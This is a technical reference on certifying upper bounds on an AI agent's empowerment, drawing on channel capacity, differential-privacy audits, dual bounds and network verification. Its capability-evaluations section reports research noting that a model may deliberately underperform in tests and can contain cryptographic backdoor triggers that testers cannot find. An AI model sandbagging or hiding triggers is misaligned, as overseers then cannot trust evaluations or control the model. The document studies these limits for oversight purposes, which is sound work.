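Setting the noise to zero doesn't loosen the bound here because the corridor is deterministic, but in a noisy environment it can make the bound useless. Suppose an agent types 100 random bits, and a screen then shows 100 random bits that are unrelated to what the agent typed. The mutual information is zero, but the end states have an entropy of 100 bits. To lower the bound, the tester must prove that the display is noise. In a log of 10,000 trials, no typed string will occur twice, so the same log could come from a screen that uses a fixed rule to scramble each typed string into a different display. The mutual information would then be 100 bits. A sound bound computed from this log must therefore stay at about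 100 bits.

Typing the same string repeatedly would expose a fixed rule, but it wouldn't prove that the display has 100 bits of noise. The screen might pick at random from a separate list of seven billion displays for each string, and 10,000 picks would very probably contain no repeat. The limit of order ln N on certifiable entropy applies here, so 10,000 repetitions can certify at most about 34 bits of noise. Even if the tester could do this for every string and treated each one separately, the upper bound on empowerment would still be about 66 bits when the true value is zero.

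In their conclusion, McAllester and Stratos say that lower bounds on entropy can be viewed as "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", by which they mean a model that predicts data far better than any current one. Every predictor's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy, and a better predictor lowers that bound. A lower bound on the entropy is a claim that no predictor will ever get below a certain loss, and they find it unsurprising that a sample can't establish this. For example, a gigabyte of output from a pseudo-random number generator may pass every standard test of randomness, but if the generator started from a 128-bit seed, the output has at most 128 bits of entropy, and anyone who works out the seed can predict all of it. To certify the noise in the screen's display, a tester would have to show that nobody could ever find a connection between the typing and the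 result.

A bound on one policy might be enough if the agent were certain to keep to it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask how far observed behaviour determines what an agent will do when its environment changes. They assume that the agent is competent and derive bounds on how much it would prefer one action to another. These bounds are tight, so the same data can't support narrower ones. They call an agent "weakly predictable" if just one action is provably suboptimal for it. The agent could still choose any of the other actions, and an upper bound on empowerment has to cover them all.

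### Finite sets of actions and outcomes

Trials can produce an upper bound if the tester knows a maximum number of possible actions and outcomes and can try each action many times. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives an interval that holds for every distribution on finite sets and every sample size. The paper first bounds how far the observed frequencies of action–outcome pairs can be from the true probabilities, and then how much mutual information can change over that distance.

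For 1,000 actions and 1,000 outcomes, the tester needs about 140 million samples to reduce the distance to 0.1. (The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it ranges from 0 to 2.) Even then, the interval extends 2.9 bits either side of the estimate, and the largest possible empowerment is just under 10 bits. Narrowing the interval to one bit either side takes about 1.3 billion samples.

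For small sets, the intervals are practical. Stefani and colleagues give an example with the same probabilities as the two-button machine, whose true mutual information is 0.531 bits. With 100,000 samples, the simple formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.69 bits, and a refined version that makes more use of the observed frequencies narrows it to 0.52 to 0.55 bits.

Their other example shows why such an interval can't be used directly for empowerment. The machine now makes an error 20% of the time, and its user presses the same button in 90% of trials. The true mutual information is 0.105 bits, and the upper ends of the two intervals are 0.26 and 0.16 bits. But the machine's capacity, which is reached when the user presses the buttons equally often, is 0.278 bits. Both intervals contain the true mutual information, but both lie entirely below the capacity.

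*Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification* (Egger, Bitar and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for finite sets, in order to help a transmitter pick the best of several noisy channels. The tester tries every input equally often, records how often each output follows, and calculates the capacity of the channel that these frequencies describe. This gives a capacity estimate with a margin of error, and the tester doesn't need to know the best source distribution in advance. Testing every input equally often makes sense because a large error about any one of them could distort the estimate.

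For 1,000 actions and 1,000 outcomes, their formula gives about 80 billion trials for a margin of one bit at 95% confidence, or 80 million for each action. That many trials is sufficient, but a sharper analysis might reduce the number. Stefani and colleagues say their method leaves much room for improvement. The trouble is that, in Egger and colleagues' analysis, the number of trials depends mainly on the number of inputs multiplied by the number of outputs, and an agent that makes ten successive choices from 1,000 actions has 10³⁰ possible inputs.

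Grouping similar outcomes together doesn't help with an upper bound. Stefani and colleagues note that when a variable has infinitely many values, sorting them into a finite number of bins still gives a valid lower bound. It doesn't give an upper bound, because differences between values in the same bin may carry information.

### Smooth dynamics and known noise

In a physical environment, similar actions often have similar results, so each trial also gives information about nearby untried actions. Suppose an action consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and changing each number by at most d moves the end state by at most Ld, for some known constant L. The tester divides each range into ten equal parts and tries every combination of the parts' midpoints. Every possible action then differs from a tested one by at most 0.05 in each number, so its end state is within 0.05L of one the tester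 has seen.

Testing all 10¹⁰ cells in this grid at one trial per second takes 317 years, and halving the cell width multiplies the number of trials by 1,024. For a robot arm with seven joints, a ten-step action sequence has 70 dimensions rather than ten. The tester must also decide how small a difference in the end state to count, because a continuous environment without noise can carry unlimited information.

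Smoothness is also least plausible where hidden influence is most likely. The lock in the corridor isn't smooth, and neither are passwords, permissions and most software.

Known noise helps more than either of these assumptions, because it supplies the very term that data can't. Imagine a cart on a circular track with 100 marked positions. Wherever the agent sends it, a mechanism then moves it to one of ten neighbouring positions with equal probability. The noise is log₂ 10 bits whatever the agent does, and the end state has an entropy of at most log₂ 100 bits, so

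$$I(A;S') \;\le\; \log_2 100 - \log_2 10 = \log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

This holds for every policy, so it bounds empowerment itself without any trials. The bound comes from a known model of the mechanism, and it depends entirely on the mechanism being as random as its designer believes. If the mechanism runs on a pseudo-random generator and the agent can read the seed, the agent can allow for each displacement in advance and reach any of the 100 positions.

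### Audits of differential privacy

Privacy researchers have long added known noise deliberately. *Differential privacy* limits how much an algorithm's output can depend on any one person's record. An algorithm has privacy level ε if replacing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means less leakage. Designers typically achieve this by adding random noise of a known kind, then prove an upper bound on ε.

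An *audit* bounds the leakage from below. The auditor picks two datasets that differ in one record, runs the algorithm many times on each, and measures how well one can guess from an output which dataset produced it. Good guesses show that the algorithm leaks at least a certain amount. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines an audit as a procedure that returns a lower bound on the privacy parameter at a chosen level of confidence. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the provider's claim as an upper bound on the true value. If the audit's lower bound is higher than the claimed value, the claim is false, but an audit that finds no violation doesn't prove the claim.

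One reason is that empowerment, like differential privacy, is defined by the worst case over inputs. According to *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025), full verification would have to cover every pair of neighbouring datasets, so auditors who can only observe outputs test just one chosen pair. A tester who measures mutual information under one source distribution likewise checks only one of the possible cases.

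Rare outputs cause a separate problem. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) describes an algorithm called All or Nothing, which publishes its entire input with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. Formally, it provides no privacy, because ε is infinite for any p above zero. But an auditor who runs it once and guesses which records went in will be right only ½ + p/2 of the time, which is barely better than chance when p is small. The paper notes that no audit with a limited number of runs can avoid this problem. If p is 1/1024, the probability that 500 runs reveal nothing is about 0.61, the same as for 500 random trials at the locked door.

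Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, prove that without any information about the algorithm, no finite number of queries can verify the strict form of differential privacy. An untrusted description of the algorithm makes verification possible, but the number of queries needed grows without limit as the probability of the rarest output approaches zero. They conclude that either the verifier must accept a weaker guarantee that ignores unlikely inputs and outputs, or the owner must disclose more. A regulator with a ceiling on empowerment has much the same choice. It can accept a ceiling that disregards rare action sequences, which would let the locked corridor pass, or it can require more disclosure, in this case the floor plan.

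*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without assumptions, no algorithm can estimate ε from outputs alone, however low the required precision and confidence. If the output probabilities vary smoothly, a guarantee is again possible, by dividing the inputs into buckets and testing the midpoints. In the paper's experiments with a standard type of noise, this took about 400 times fewer samples than the theorem requires. Worst-case sample sizes can therefore be far larger than well-behaved systems need, and the same may be true of the large figures for capacity.

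But the person who vouches for the smoothness may have an interest in the result. Gorla and colleagues warn that a provider could misstate both the privacy level and the smoothness to make the estimator appear to confirm a false claim. They propose a check that can catch this, although it works poorly when the true smoothness is close to the claimed one. A developer's claim that an agent's environment is smooth deserves the same scrutiny.

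Unlimited data would solve many of these problems in principle, but any real test set is finite. *F-BLEAU* (2019), which introduces a tool for estimating information leaks, notes that all its methods converge to the right answer as the number of examples grows, but that neither they nor any other estimator can guarantee their accuracy on a finite sample.

Keinan and colleagues point out that a proven upper bound on ε can be very loose, and that errors in the analysis or the code can make it wrong. Audits are valuable because they can expose such errors. Lower-bound estimators of empowerment could likewise expose errors in a developer's claimed proof that an agent stays within its empowerment ceiling.

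### Capability evaluations

AI developers test models for dangerous skills such as breaking into computer systems. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that these tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with further training, better tools or a different prompt, and no principled method exists for telling whether testers have found the most it can do.

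Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, by now an old model. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, it initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. They say that scores on some other benchmarks have risen more steadily while the underlying model stayed the same. A tester could add a safety margin based on past improvements, but the next improvement could exceed it.

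They make a partial exception for misuse. If the danger comes from people who might misuse a model, testers only need to be better than those people at bringing out its abilities. This may be possible when the testers have more access and the developer keeps the model secure. The exception doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which may use its abilities better than any tester can or deliberately do badly in tests.

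*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) quantifies a related problem. It considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden feature of the situation that testers seldom encounter but users may encounter often. If the number of tests multiplied by the probability of encountering that feature is around one or less, the results don't determine whether the model is safe, even if testers choose each test in light of earlier ones. For 500 random trials at the locked door, the product is about 0.49. The paper also proves that a model can contain a cryptographic trigger that no tester with realistic computing power could find without knowing its secret. Testers with access to the model's internals can overcome these limits if the signs of the hidden behaviour there are strong enough to measure.

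One advantage of limiting empowerment rather than capability is that an upper bound on empowerment can be a claim about the environment alone. Capacity already assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of its actions, so an agent that hides its skills from a tester doesn't invalidate the bound. It still can't enter a room that engineers have welded shut, for example. An upper bound on capability has to cover everything a model might be able to do, under any training or tools.

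## Provable upper bounds when the dynamics are known

A tester who knows an environment's dynamics, meaning the probability of every result given every action, can prove an upper bound on empowerment without finding the agent's best way of acting. The tester picks one probability distribution over results and calculates the furthest any single action could move the actual distribution from it.

### The dual upper bound

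Let q be any distribution over future states. It serves as the *reference distribution*, and it may be a pure guess. For any source distribution ω, inserting q into the definition of mutual information gives

$$I_\omega(A;S') = \sum_a \omega(a)\,D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot|a)\,\|\,q\big) \;-\; D_{KL}\big(p_\omega\,\|\,q\big)$$

Here p(·|a) is the distribution of results after action a, and p_ω is the overall distribution of results under ω. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, use this identity to derive an upper bound on capacity. The last term is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and dropping it can only raise the total. What remains is an average over actions, which can't exceed the largest value for any one action. The largest value doesn't depend on ω, so it limits the mutual information for every source distribution, including the best one:

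$$\mathcal{E} \;\le\; \max_a\, D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot|a)\,\|\,q\big)$$

This is the *dual upper bound*. Barber and Agakov's lower bound also comes from dropping a KL divergence, but in their formula the divergence is added, so dropping it lowers the total.

A poor choice of q makes the bound loose but never invalid, as Häger and Agrell point out in *Data-Driven Estimation of Capacity Upper Bounds* (2022). The bound is exact when q is the distribution of results that an optimal source produces. Tsur and colleagues note that this distribution is unique even when several sources are optimal.

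In the machine with two buttons, each button lights its own lamp with probability 0.9. If a tester guesses that the left lamp lights 60% of the time, then q = (0.6, 0.4). The divergence is 0.326 bits for the left button and 0.794 bits for the right, so empowerment is at most 0.794 bits. With q = (0.5, 0.5), both divergences are 0.531 bits, which is the exact capacity.

The maximum must cover every action, including those nobody has tried. The model that limited random play in the locked corridor to 1.2 bits assigned 99% probability to staying in the corridor. Using that model as the reference distribution gives an upper bound of 16.6 bits on empowerment, because a sequence that opens the door leads to a room with a probability of only 1 in 102,400 under the model. A uniform reference over the 1,025 end states gives the exact 10.0 bits. Taking the maximum over only the 500 failed sequences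 would give 0.0145 bits, which isn't an upper bound on empowerment.

### Blahut–Arimoto from both sides

In a small environment, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can find the best reference distribution along with the best source. Each step calculates the overall distribution of results under the current source, uses it as the reference, and finds the divergence D(a) of each action from it. The average of these divergences under the current source is the mutual information, which is a lower bound on empowerment. The largest is the dual upper bound. The algorithm then moves probability towards actions with distinctive results:

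$$\omega_{\text{new}}(a) \;\propto\; \omega(a)\,2^{D(a)}$$

Starting from an agent that presses the left button 90% of the time, the two-button machine gives these figures:

| Share of left presses | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.211 | 1.786 |
| 0.728 | 0.433 | 1.075 |
| 0.592 | 0.515 | 0.718 |
| 0.534 | 0.529 | 0.595 |

A tester with a ceiling of 0.8 bits could stop at the third row and pass the machine, although the source is still some way from optimal. If the ceiling were 0.4 bits, the tester could stop at the second row and fail the machine.

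In a deterministic environment, a single update makes the lower and upper bounds equal if the starting source gives every action some probability. For the corridor, random play gives a lower bound of 0.021 bits and an upper bound of 20 bits. After one update, the source reaches all 1,025 end states equally often, and both bounds are 10.0 bits. This works because the calculation covers all 1,048,576 action sequences and uses the known end state of each.

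There is also a guarantee that holds before the algorithm runs. With N actions, the lower bound is within (log₂ N)/n bits of the capacity after n steps (Sutter, Sutter and colleagues, 2014, *Efficient Approximation of Channel Capacities*). This guarantee can be very cautious. For the corridor, it guarantees an error of at most 0.01 bits only after 2,000 steps, although one step gives the exact answer.

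Sutter and colleagues instead minimise the dual bound directly. The maximum over actions has sharp corners, which slow down ordinary optimisation, so they replace it with a smooth approximation whose error they control. Each run produces a source, which gives a lower bound, and a dual solution, which gives an upper bound. Their theorem limits the gap between the two in advance, and the gap a run achieves is often much smaller. Blahut–Arimoto also gives an upper bound if the dual bound is evaluated at each step, as the two-button figures show, but Sutter and colleagues list none for it in their comparison and report the achieved gap as an advantage of their method.

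On a random channel with 10,000 actions and 100 outcomes, the new method bounded the capacity between 0.4069 and 0.4131 bits after 19 minutes. This gap of 0.006 bits was much smaller than the 0.1 guaranteed by the theorem. Blahut–Arimoto took 12 minutes to reach an a priori error bound of 0.01 bits, while the new method took about three hours. The computation required by the new method grows more slowly with the number of actions than Blahut–Arimoto's, but faster with the number of outcomes.

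Sutter and colleagues' theorem also assumes that every action has a positive probability of leading to every outcome, which rules out deterministic environments. To cover these, they replace each zero with a tiny probability and widen the bounds to allow for the change. On a channel that loses 40% of its bits and has a capacity of exactly 0.6, the upper bound was 0.6024 with the largest change they tried and 0.6000 with the smallest.

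Both methods need the exact probabilities and a list of all the actions. A corridor with 150 binary moves has about 10⁴⁵ action sequences, too many to list. Continuous environments have infinitely many, and *Efficient Empowerment* describes how researchers handled them by estimating Blahut–Arimoto's KL divergences from random samples. Sampling removes the guarantee, because an estimated divergence may be too small, and the largest estimate may then be below the true maximum.

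### A neural network with a proven range

The dual bound can cover infinitely many actions if we prove a limit on the divergence for all of them at once. Neural network verifiers can provide such a proof. The derivation and numerical examples below are original to this reference.

Suppose that action a takes a robot to the point f(a) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, where f is a neural network whose weights the tester can read. Suppose also that a verifier has proved that f(a) lies within distance R of some point c for every allowed action. As the reference distribution, take a Gaussian centred on c with a larger variance τ². The divergence between the two Gaussians is

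$$D(a) = \frac{d}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right) + \frac{\|f(a)-c\|^2}{2\tau^2}$$

Only the last term depends on the action, and it is at most R²/(2τ²). The tester is free to choose τ², and the choice that gives the smallest bound is τ² = σ² + R²/d. With this value, everything except the logarithm cancels:

$$\frac{d}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}-1\right) + \frac{R^2}{2\tau^2} = \frac{d}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2 + R^2/d}{\tau^2} - 1\right) = 0$$

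The bound is therefore

$$\mathcal{E} \;\le\; \frac{d}{2}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{R^2}{d\,\sigma^2}\right) \text{ nats}$$

In two dimensions with σ = 0.5, proving that the radius R is at most 3 gives a bound of 4.25 bits, which is under a 5-bit ceiling, so the robot passes. If the verifier can prove only that R is at most 6, the bound is 6.19 bits and the robot can't pass, even if its true radius is still 3. To pass the robot, the verifier has to prove that R is at most about 3.9.

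If the robot can reach every point of the disc of radius 3, its empowerment is at least 2.9 bits, by a standard inequality for the entropy of sums. The upper bound of 4.25 bits is then at most 1.3 bits too high. Some slack is unavoidable in a formula this simple. In one dimension, the formula gives the capacity of a Gaussian channel whose signal has an *average* power of R², whereas f(a) must always stay within R of the centre. Häger and Agrell note that the capacity under this stricter limit has no closed-form expression.

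The shape of the range matters too. If a verifier proves a separate limit rᵢ for each coordinate, a reference with a separate variance for each coordinate gives

$$\mathcal{E} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\!\left(1+\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ nats}$$

A robot that can move 3 units either way along a rail but only 0.1 units across it has at most 2.63 bits of empowerment by this formula. Using a circle that encloses the same range gives a looser upper bound of 4.25 bits.

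### How a verifier finds the radius

Verifiers commonly combine two techniques. The first, *bound propagation*, starts with the range of allowed actions and calculates, layer by layer, a range containing every value that each unit of the network can take. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the largest value of each input with a positive weight and the smallest value of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns a range of −6 to 6 into 0 to 6. No step excludes a value that the network could produce, so the final range contains every possible output.

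It can also be much too wide. Consider a network with one input, two ReLU units and one output:

$$f(a) = \text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(-a), \qquad -6 \le a \le 6$$

Each unit ranges from 0 to 6, so bound propagation puts the output between 0 and 12, a radius of 6 around the midpoint. But the two units can't both be at 6, because one is zero whenever the other is positive. Bound propagation doesn't account for this because it treats them separately.

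*Branch-and-bound* fixes this by dividing the range of actions and bounding each part separately. For actions between 0 and 6, the second unit is always zero and the output lies between 0 and 6. The same holds for actions between −6 and 0, with the units swapped. The output therefore lies between 0 and 6 for all actions, which gives a radius of 3. This range is exact, because the network computes the absolute value of a. With σ = 0.5, the single split reduces the bound on empowerment from 3.59 bits to 2.60.

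The verifier keeps splitting the parts with the loosest bounds until R is small enough or time runs out. If it stops early, the current R is still valid. The number of splits needed can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units in the network.

The verifier analyzes the formula that f computes, so it doesn't have to run the robot, as a tester with a grid of trials would. Its proof is therefore about f, and doesn't show that f describes the real robot. Capacity duality and network verification are established techniques, but a brief search found no published certified upper bound on an agent's empowerment.

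### Why the noise has to be real

As σ shrinks towards zero, the Gaussian bound grows without limit. When σ is small, halving it adds about d bits. The bound grows because empowerment itself does. An agent that can place an object at any point on a line with perfect precision could encode any amount of information in the digits of the object's position.

Researchers who use empowerment as a drive can often ignore this. *C-STEP* (2026), which uses empowerment to make mobile robots safer, analyses a deterministic system with a little Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε added. In one dimension its capacity is

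$$\max_{p(a)} h\big(g(s,a)\big) - \ln\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\big)$$

where g gives the next state and h is the *differential entropy*, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. The second term is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which state has the most empowerment, and *C-STEP* defines empowerment by the first term alone. Similarly, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the agent's sensors, partly as a realistic model and partly to keep the capacity finite.

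Whether a system passes a ceiling set in bits can depend on the size of the noise. With R = 3 in two dimensions, the bound is 4.25 bits for σ = 0.5 but 10.8 bits for σ = 0.05. A developer free to choose σ could pass a 5-bit ceiling by assuming a noisier robot. Either σ has to describe physical noise that the agent can't predict or remove, or the regulator has to fix a precision and accept that the ceiling doesn't cover any finer influence.

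### Counting the futures

The simplest upper bounds come from counting. If the agent can only end up in one of N states, take the uniform distribution over those states as the reference. The divergence of each action is then log₂ N minus the entropy of the action's own results, so

$$\mathcal{E} \;\le\; \log_2 N - \min_a H(S'\,|\,A=a) \;\le\; \log_2 N$$

The 3.3-bit limit for the cart on the circular track is an example. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) counts distinct results in environments without noise to study agents that rebuild their surroundings. It also describes an "impoverished" version of empowerment that considers only a selected subset of the possible action sequences. This makes longer horizons feasible to compute, but it gives a lower bound because the count can miss states that only the excluded sequences reach. An upper bound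 must account for the states reached by every possible sequence.

An *over-approximation* of the reachable set gives an upper bound. This set contains every state the agent can reach and may contain others. The bound is still valid, though higher, if the set includes extra states, but it can be invalid if a reachable state is missing. A program builds such a set by starting with the current state and, at each step, adding every state that any action could lead to from the states already in it.

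A robot on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. Ten moves allow 5¹⁰ action sequences, or 23.2 bits. But the robot can only end up on one of the 221 squares within ten moves of its start, so its empowerment is at most 7.8 bits. Walls can only remove squares, so the bound holds even if the tester has no map of them. The bound would fail if the robot could also push boxes, because the state would include the boxes' positions and the count would have to cover every arrangement.

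*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on empowerment that requires no knowledge of the environment beyond its interface. The paper defines an agent's *plasticity* as the influence of its observations on its actions, so an agent that ignores what it observes has none. Over the same window of time, an agent's empowerment and plasticity add up to at most the number of steps times the log of the number of possible actions or observations, whichever is smaller. The paper also shows that the sum reaches this limit for some pairs of agent and environment.

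In Abel and colleagues' framework, the empowerment in this sum belongs to one particular agent, so it corresponds to effective empowerment. An agent that spends much of its time responding to unpredictable events can therefore influence them less. This trade-off can't tighten an upper bound on capacity, because the maximum that defines capacity includes agents that follow a fixed plan whatever they observe. Abel and colleagues prove that these agents have zero plasticity, so the whole limit is available to them as empowerment.

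### Text agents

For agents that produce text, counting actions gives enormous figures. If a language model writes 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks each one from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is

$$1{,}000 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16{,}600 \text{ bits}$$

A bound this high can't show that the agent complies with a ceiling of 5 bits, or even 5,000. Using the agent's observations to bound empowerment seldom helps, because they are also text.

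If the environment saves what the agent writes, every different text leads to a different state, so the 16,600-bit bound is exact. An agent that can only write in a private notepad then has the same empowerment as one that can send the same number of tokens to a bank. A tighter proof wouldn't distinguish the two agents, because the bound is already exact for both.

A counting bound becomes useful when engineers restrict what the text can affect. Suppose the agent works in a sealed computer, and its only connection to the outside is a form with eight permitted values, which it submits once. Its influence on the outside world is then at most 3 bits, however much it writes inside and however capable it is. If it submits the form ten times, the limit is 30 bits. The proof holds only if no other connection exists, and it covers only the part of the world that the designers chose to measure.

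### Long horizons and feedback

Over long horizons, the closed-loop version of empowerment matters most, because the agent has more chances to react to events. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces this version to Capdepuy's 2011 work.

With feedback, ordinary mutual information counts influence in both directions. Suppose a screen shows a random bit at every step, and the agent always types the bit it has just seen. Over 100 steps, actions and observations share 99 bits of mutual information, although the agent has no effect on the screen. *Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only the influence of actions on what comes afterwards:

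$$I(A^K \to S^K) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} I\big(A_1,\dots,A_i;\,S_i \,\big|\, S_1,\dots,S_{i-1}\big)$$

For the copying agent, every term is zero. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all policies that react to the past. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure it in bits per window of time rather than per step, which suits a limit on what an agent can do within a given period.

The dual bound carries over. Tsur and colleagues show that for any reference distribution T over whole courses of events, directed information is at most the largest KL divergence from T that any deterministic strategy can produce. The maximum now runs over strategies, of which there are even more than action sequences. But if everyone can see the full state, the tester can pick a reference that depends only on the current state, and the divergence then splits into a sum over steps. Finding the largest total becomes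 an ordinary planning problem, in which the agent earns a reward for each surprising move:

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \Big[ D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,T(\cdot|s)\big) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_0 = 0$$

The empowerment over K steps from state s is at most V_K(s). In an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a horizon of 100 steps allows 10¹⁰⁰ action sequences, but computing V_K involves only a million combinations of step, state and action. However, V_K limits the agent's influence on the whole trajectory, so it may be much larger than the agent's influence on the final state.

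This also extends the Gaussian example to longer horizons. If a verifier proves that, from every state, any single action moves the robot to within R of some known point, then every reward in the planning problem is at most the one-step bound. With R = 3 and σ = 0.5 in two dimensions, the upper bound for ten steps is 42.5 bits.

In many environments, part of the state is hidden. Information theorists model these as *finite-state channels*, in which the result of an input depends on an internal state that earlier inputs may have changed. The difficulty is that each observation can depend on the entire past. Tsur and colleagues describe a way round it that uses a *Q-graph*, a diagram with a finite number of nodes in which each new observation moves a marker from one node to another. The current node is a summary of everything observed so far. Someone who knows only the summary is at least as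 uncertain about the next observation as someone who remembers everything, so

$$H(S_i\,|\,S_1,\dots,S_{i-1}) \;\le\; H(S_i\,|\,Q_{i-1})$$

Directed information is the entropy of the outputs given their full past, minus the entropy that comes from noise. Replacing the full past with a Q-graph's summary of it can only raise the first entropy and doesn't change the second, so the result is an upper bound. This holds for every Q-graph, and a well-chosen one makes the bound tight.

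Computing the bound still requires maximising over policies, and an optimiser that stopped at a local peak would return a figure that is too low and therefore not a bound. Tsur and colleagues avoid this by treating the joint probabilities of hidden state, node, action and observation as the unknowns. This makes the problem convex, so any local peak is also the global one, and standard software can solve it.

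The running example is the Ising channel, in which each output bit equals either the current input or the previous one, with equal probability. A Q-graph with four nodes gives an upper bound of 0.5755 bits per step, which is the exact capacity with feedback. A version based on the dual bound reaches the same value with less computation, but the tester has to supply a reference distribution as well as a graph.

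The Q-graph method requires that the current hidden state, the action and the observation together determine the next hidden state. Good graphs are also hard to find in large environments, because the number of candidate graphs grows very quickly with the number of nodes.

A more serious limitation for safety is that these bounds apply to a long-run average per step. If an agent can enter any of the 1,024 rooms but must then stay there, it exerts ten bits of influence, which average to zero over an unlimited number of steps. Tsur and colleagues state the dual version for *strongly connected* channels, where it is possible to get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover such irreversible acts. The planning calculation for a fixed number of steps does cover them.

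### What no algorithm can compute

Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2020), in *Shannon Meets Turing*, prove that no algorithm can calculate the long-run capacity of every finite-state channel without feedback, even with complete knowledge of the dynamics and unlimited computing power. This holds even for channels with only two inputs, two outputs and two internal states. An earlier proof needed at least 10 inputs and 62 states.

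They also show that the capacity can't always be approximated to a chosen precision. If an algorithm could produce falling upper bounds and rising lower bounds that always converged, running it until the bounds were close enough would compute the capacity. So for some channels, the gap between computable upper and lower bounds never closes. Even for the trapdoor channel, which has just two states, the exact capacity was unknown when they wrote. The best they could cite was a lower bound and, as an upper bound, the capacity with feedback.

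The theorem rules out a universal method that is always tight, but a sound method that is sometimes loose is still possible. For example, the number of steps times the log of the number of possible observations is always a valid upper bound and is easy to calculate. The theorem also concerns only the limit of ever longer sequences. Over a fixed number of steps, a finite environment with known probabilities can be written as a finite table, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can approximate its capacity to any desired precision. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when a regulator sets a ceiling for a fixed period, although the table grows exponentially with the length of the period.

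## Neural estimators that aim at upper bounds

Several neural estimators are called upper bounds or aim to be, and some of them take only samples as input. Test data alone cannot bound an agent's influence from above, so some of these estimators also need the exact probability of every result given every action, and the rest assume that a network has learned well enough. The two-button figures and the other small examples below are original to this reference.

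### Three bounds that need the true probabilities

The *variational upper bound*, which Poole and colleagues trace to Barber and Agakov, compares the results of each action with a reference distribution q and averages the divergences:

$$I_\omega(A;S') \;\le\; \sum_a \omega(a)\,D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot|a)\,\|\,q\big)$$

This is the dual upper bound with an average over actions in place of the maximum. If the two-button machine's buttons are pressed equally often, the true mutual information is 0.531 bits, and the reference distribution (0.6, 0.4) gives a bound of 0.560 bits.

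A good reference is hard to find when the results are images or long texts. One shortcut is to use a standard Gaussian whatever the data look like, but *CLUB* reports that this gives a very loose bound. The *leave-one-out bound* builds the reference from the data instead. In a batch of K trials, it judges each result against the average of the true distributions for the other trials' actions:

$$I_\omega(A;S') \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p(s'_i|a_i)}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}p(s'_i|a_j)}\right]$$

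If the average in the denominator also includes the trial's own action, the formula becomes InfoNCE with the true probabilities, which is a lower bound. The two formulas therefore bracket the mutual information without any trained network. For the two-button machine, the bracket runs from 0.265 to 1.268 bits with two trials per batch, and from 0.488 to 0.582 bits with eleven. These are averages over many batches, and an estimate from a single batch can fall on the wrong side of the true value. Poole and colleagues found that the leave-one-out bound had high bias and variance when the batch was too small.

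*CLUB* (Contrastive Log-ratio Upper Bound) compares real pairs of action and result with shuffled ones:

$$I_{CLUB} = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\big[\log p(s'|a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}\big[\log p(s'|a)\big]$$

Mutual information has the same first term as CLUB, but subtracts the average of log p(s′). Since p(s′) is itself an average of p(s′|a) over actions, CLUB replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which is never larger. CLUB therefore subtracts too little and overestimates mutual information unless action and result are independent.

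CLUB can be much too high. It gives 1.268 bits for the two-button machine, although two buttons can't carry more than 1 bit. In a deterministic environment where the agent's actions make any difference, such as the locked corridor, CLUB is infinite because some shuffled pairs have a probability of zero. But CLUB can also be too low if the tester averages only over actions that occurred. If 500 random trials never open the corridor's door, every recorded action leads to the corridor with certainty, and CLUB calculated from those trials is zero, even with the true probabilities.

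All three bounds also hold for only one source distribution. If the agent presses the left button 90% of the time, the true mutual information is 0.211 bits, the variational bound with the same reference is 0.373 bits, and CLUB is 0.456 bits. Both bounds are valid for this source distribution, but both are below the machine's capacity of 0.531 bits. To bound empowerment, a tester has to prove a bound that covers every action, as the dual upper bound does, or prove that no other source distribution would give a higher value.

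### vCLUB: a learned model in place of the probabilities

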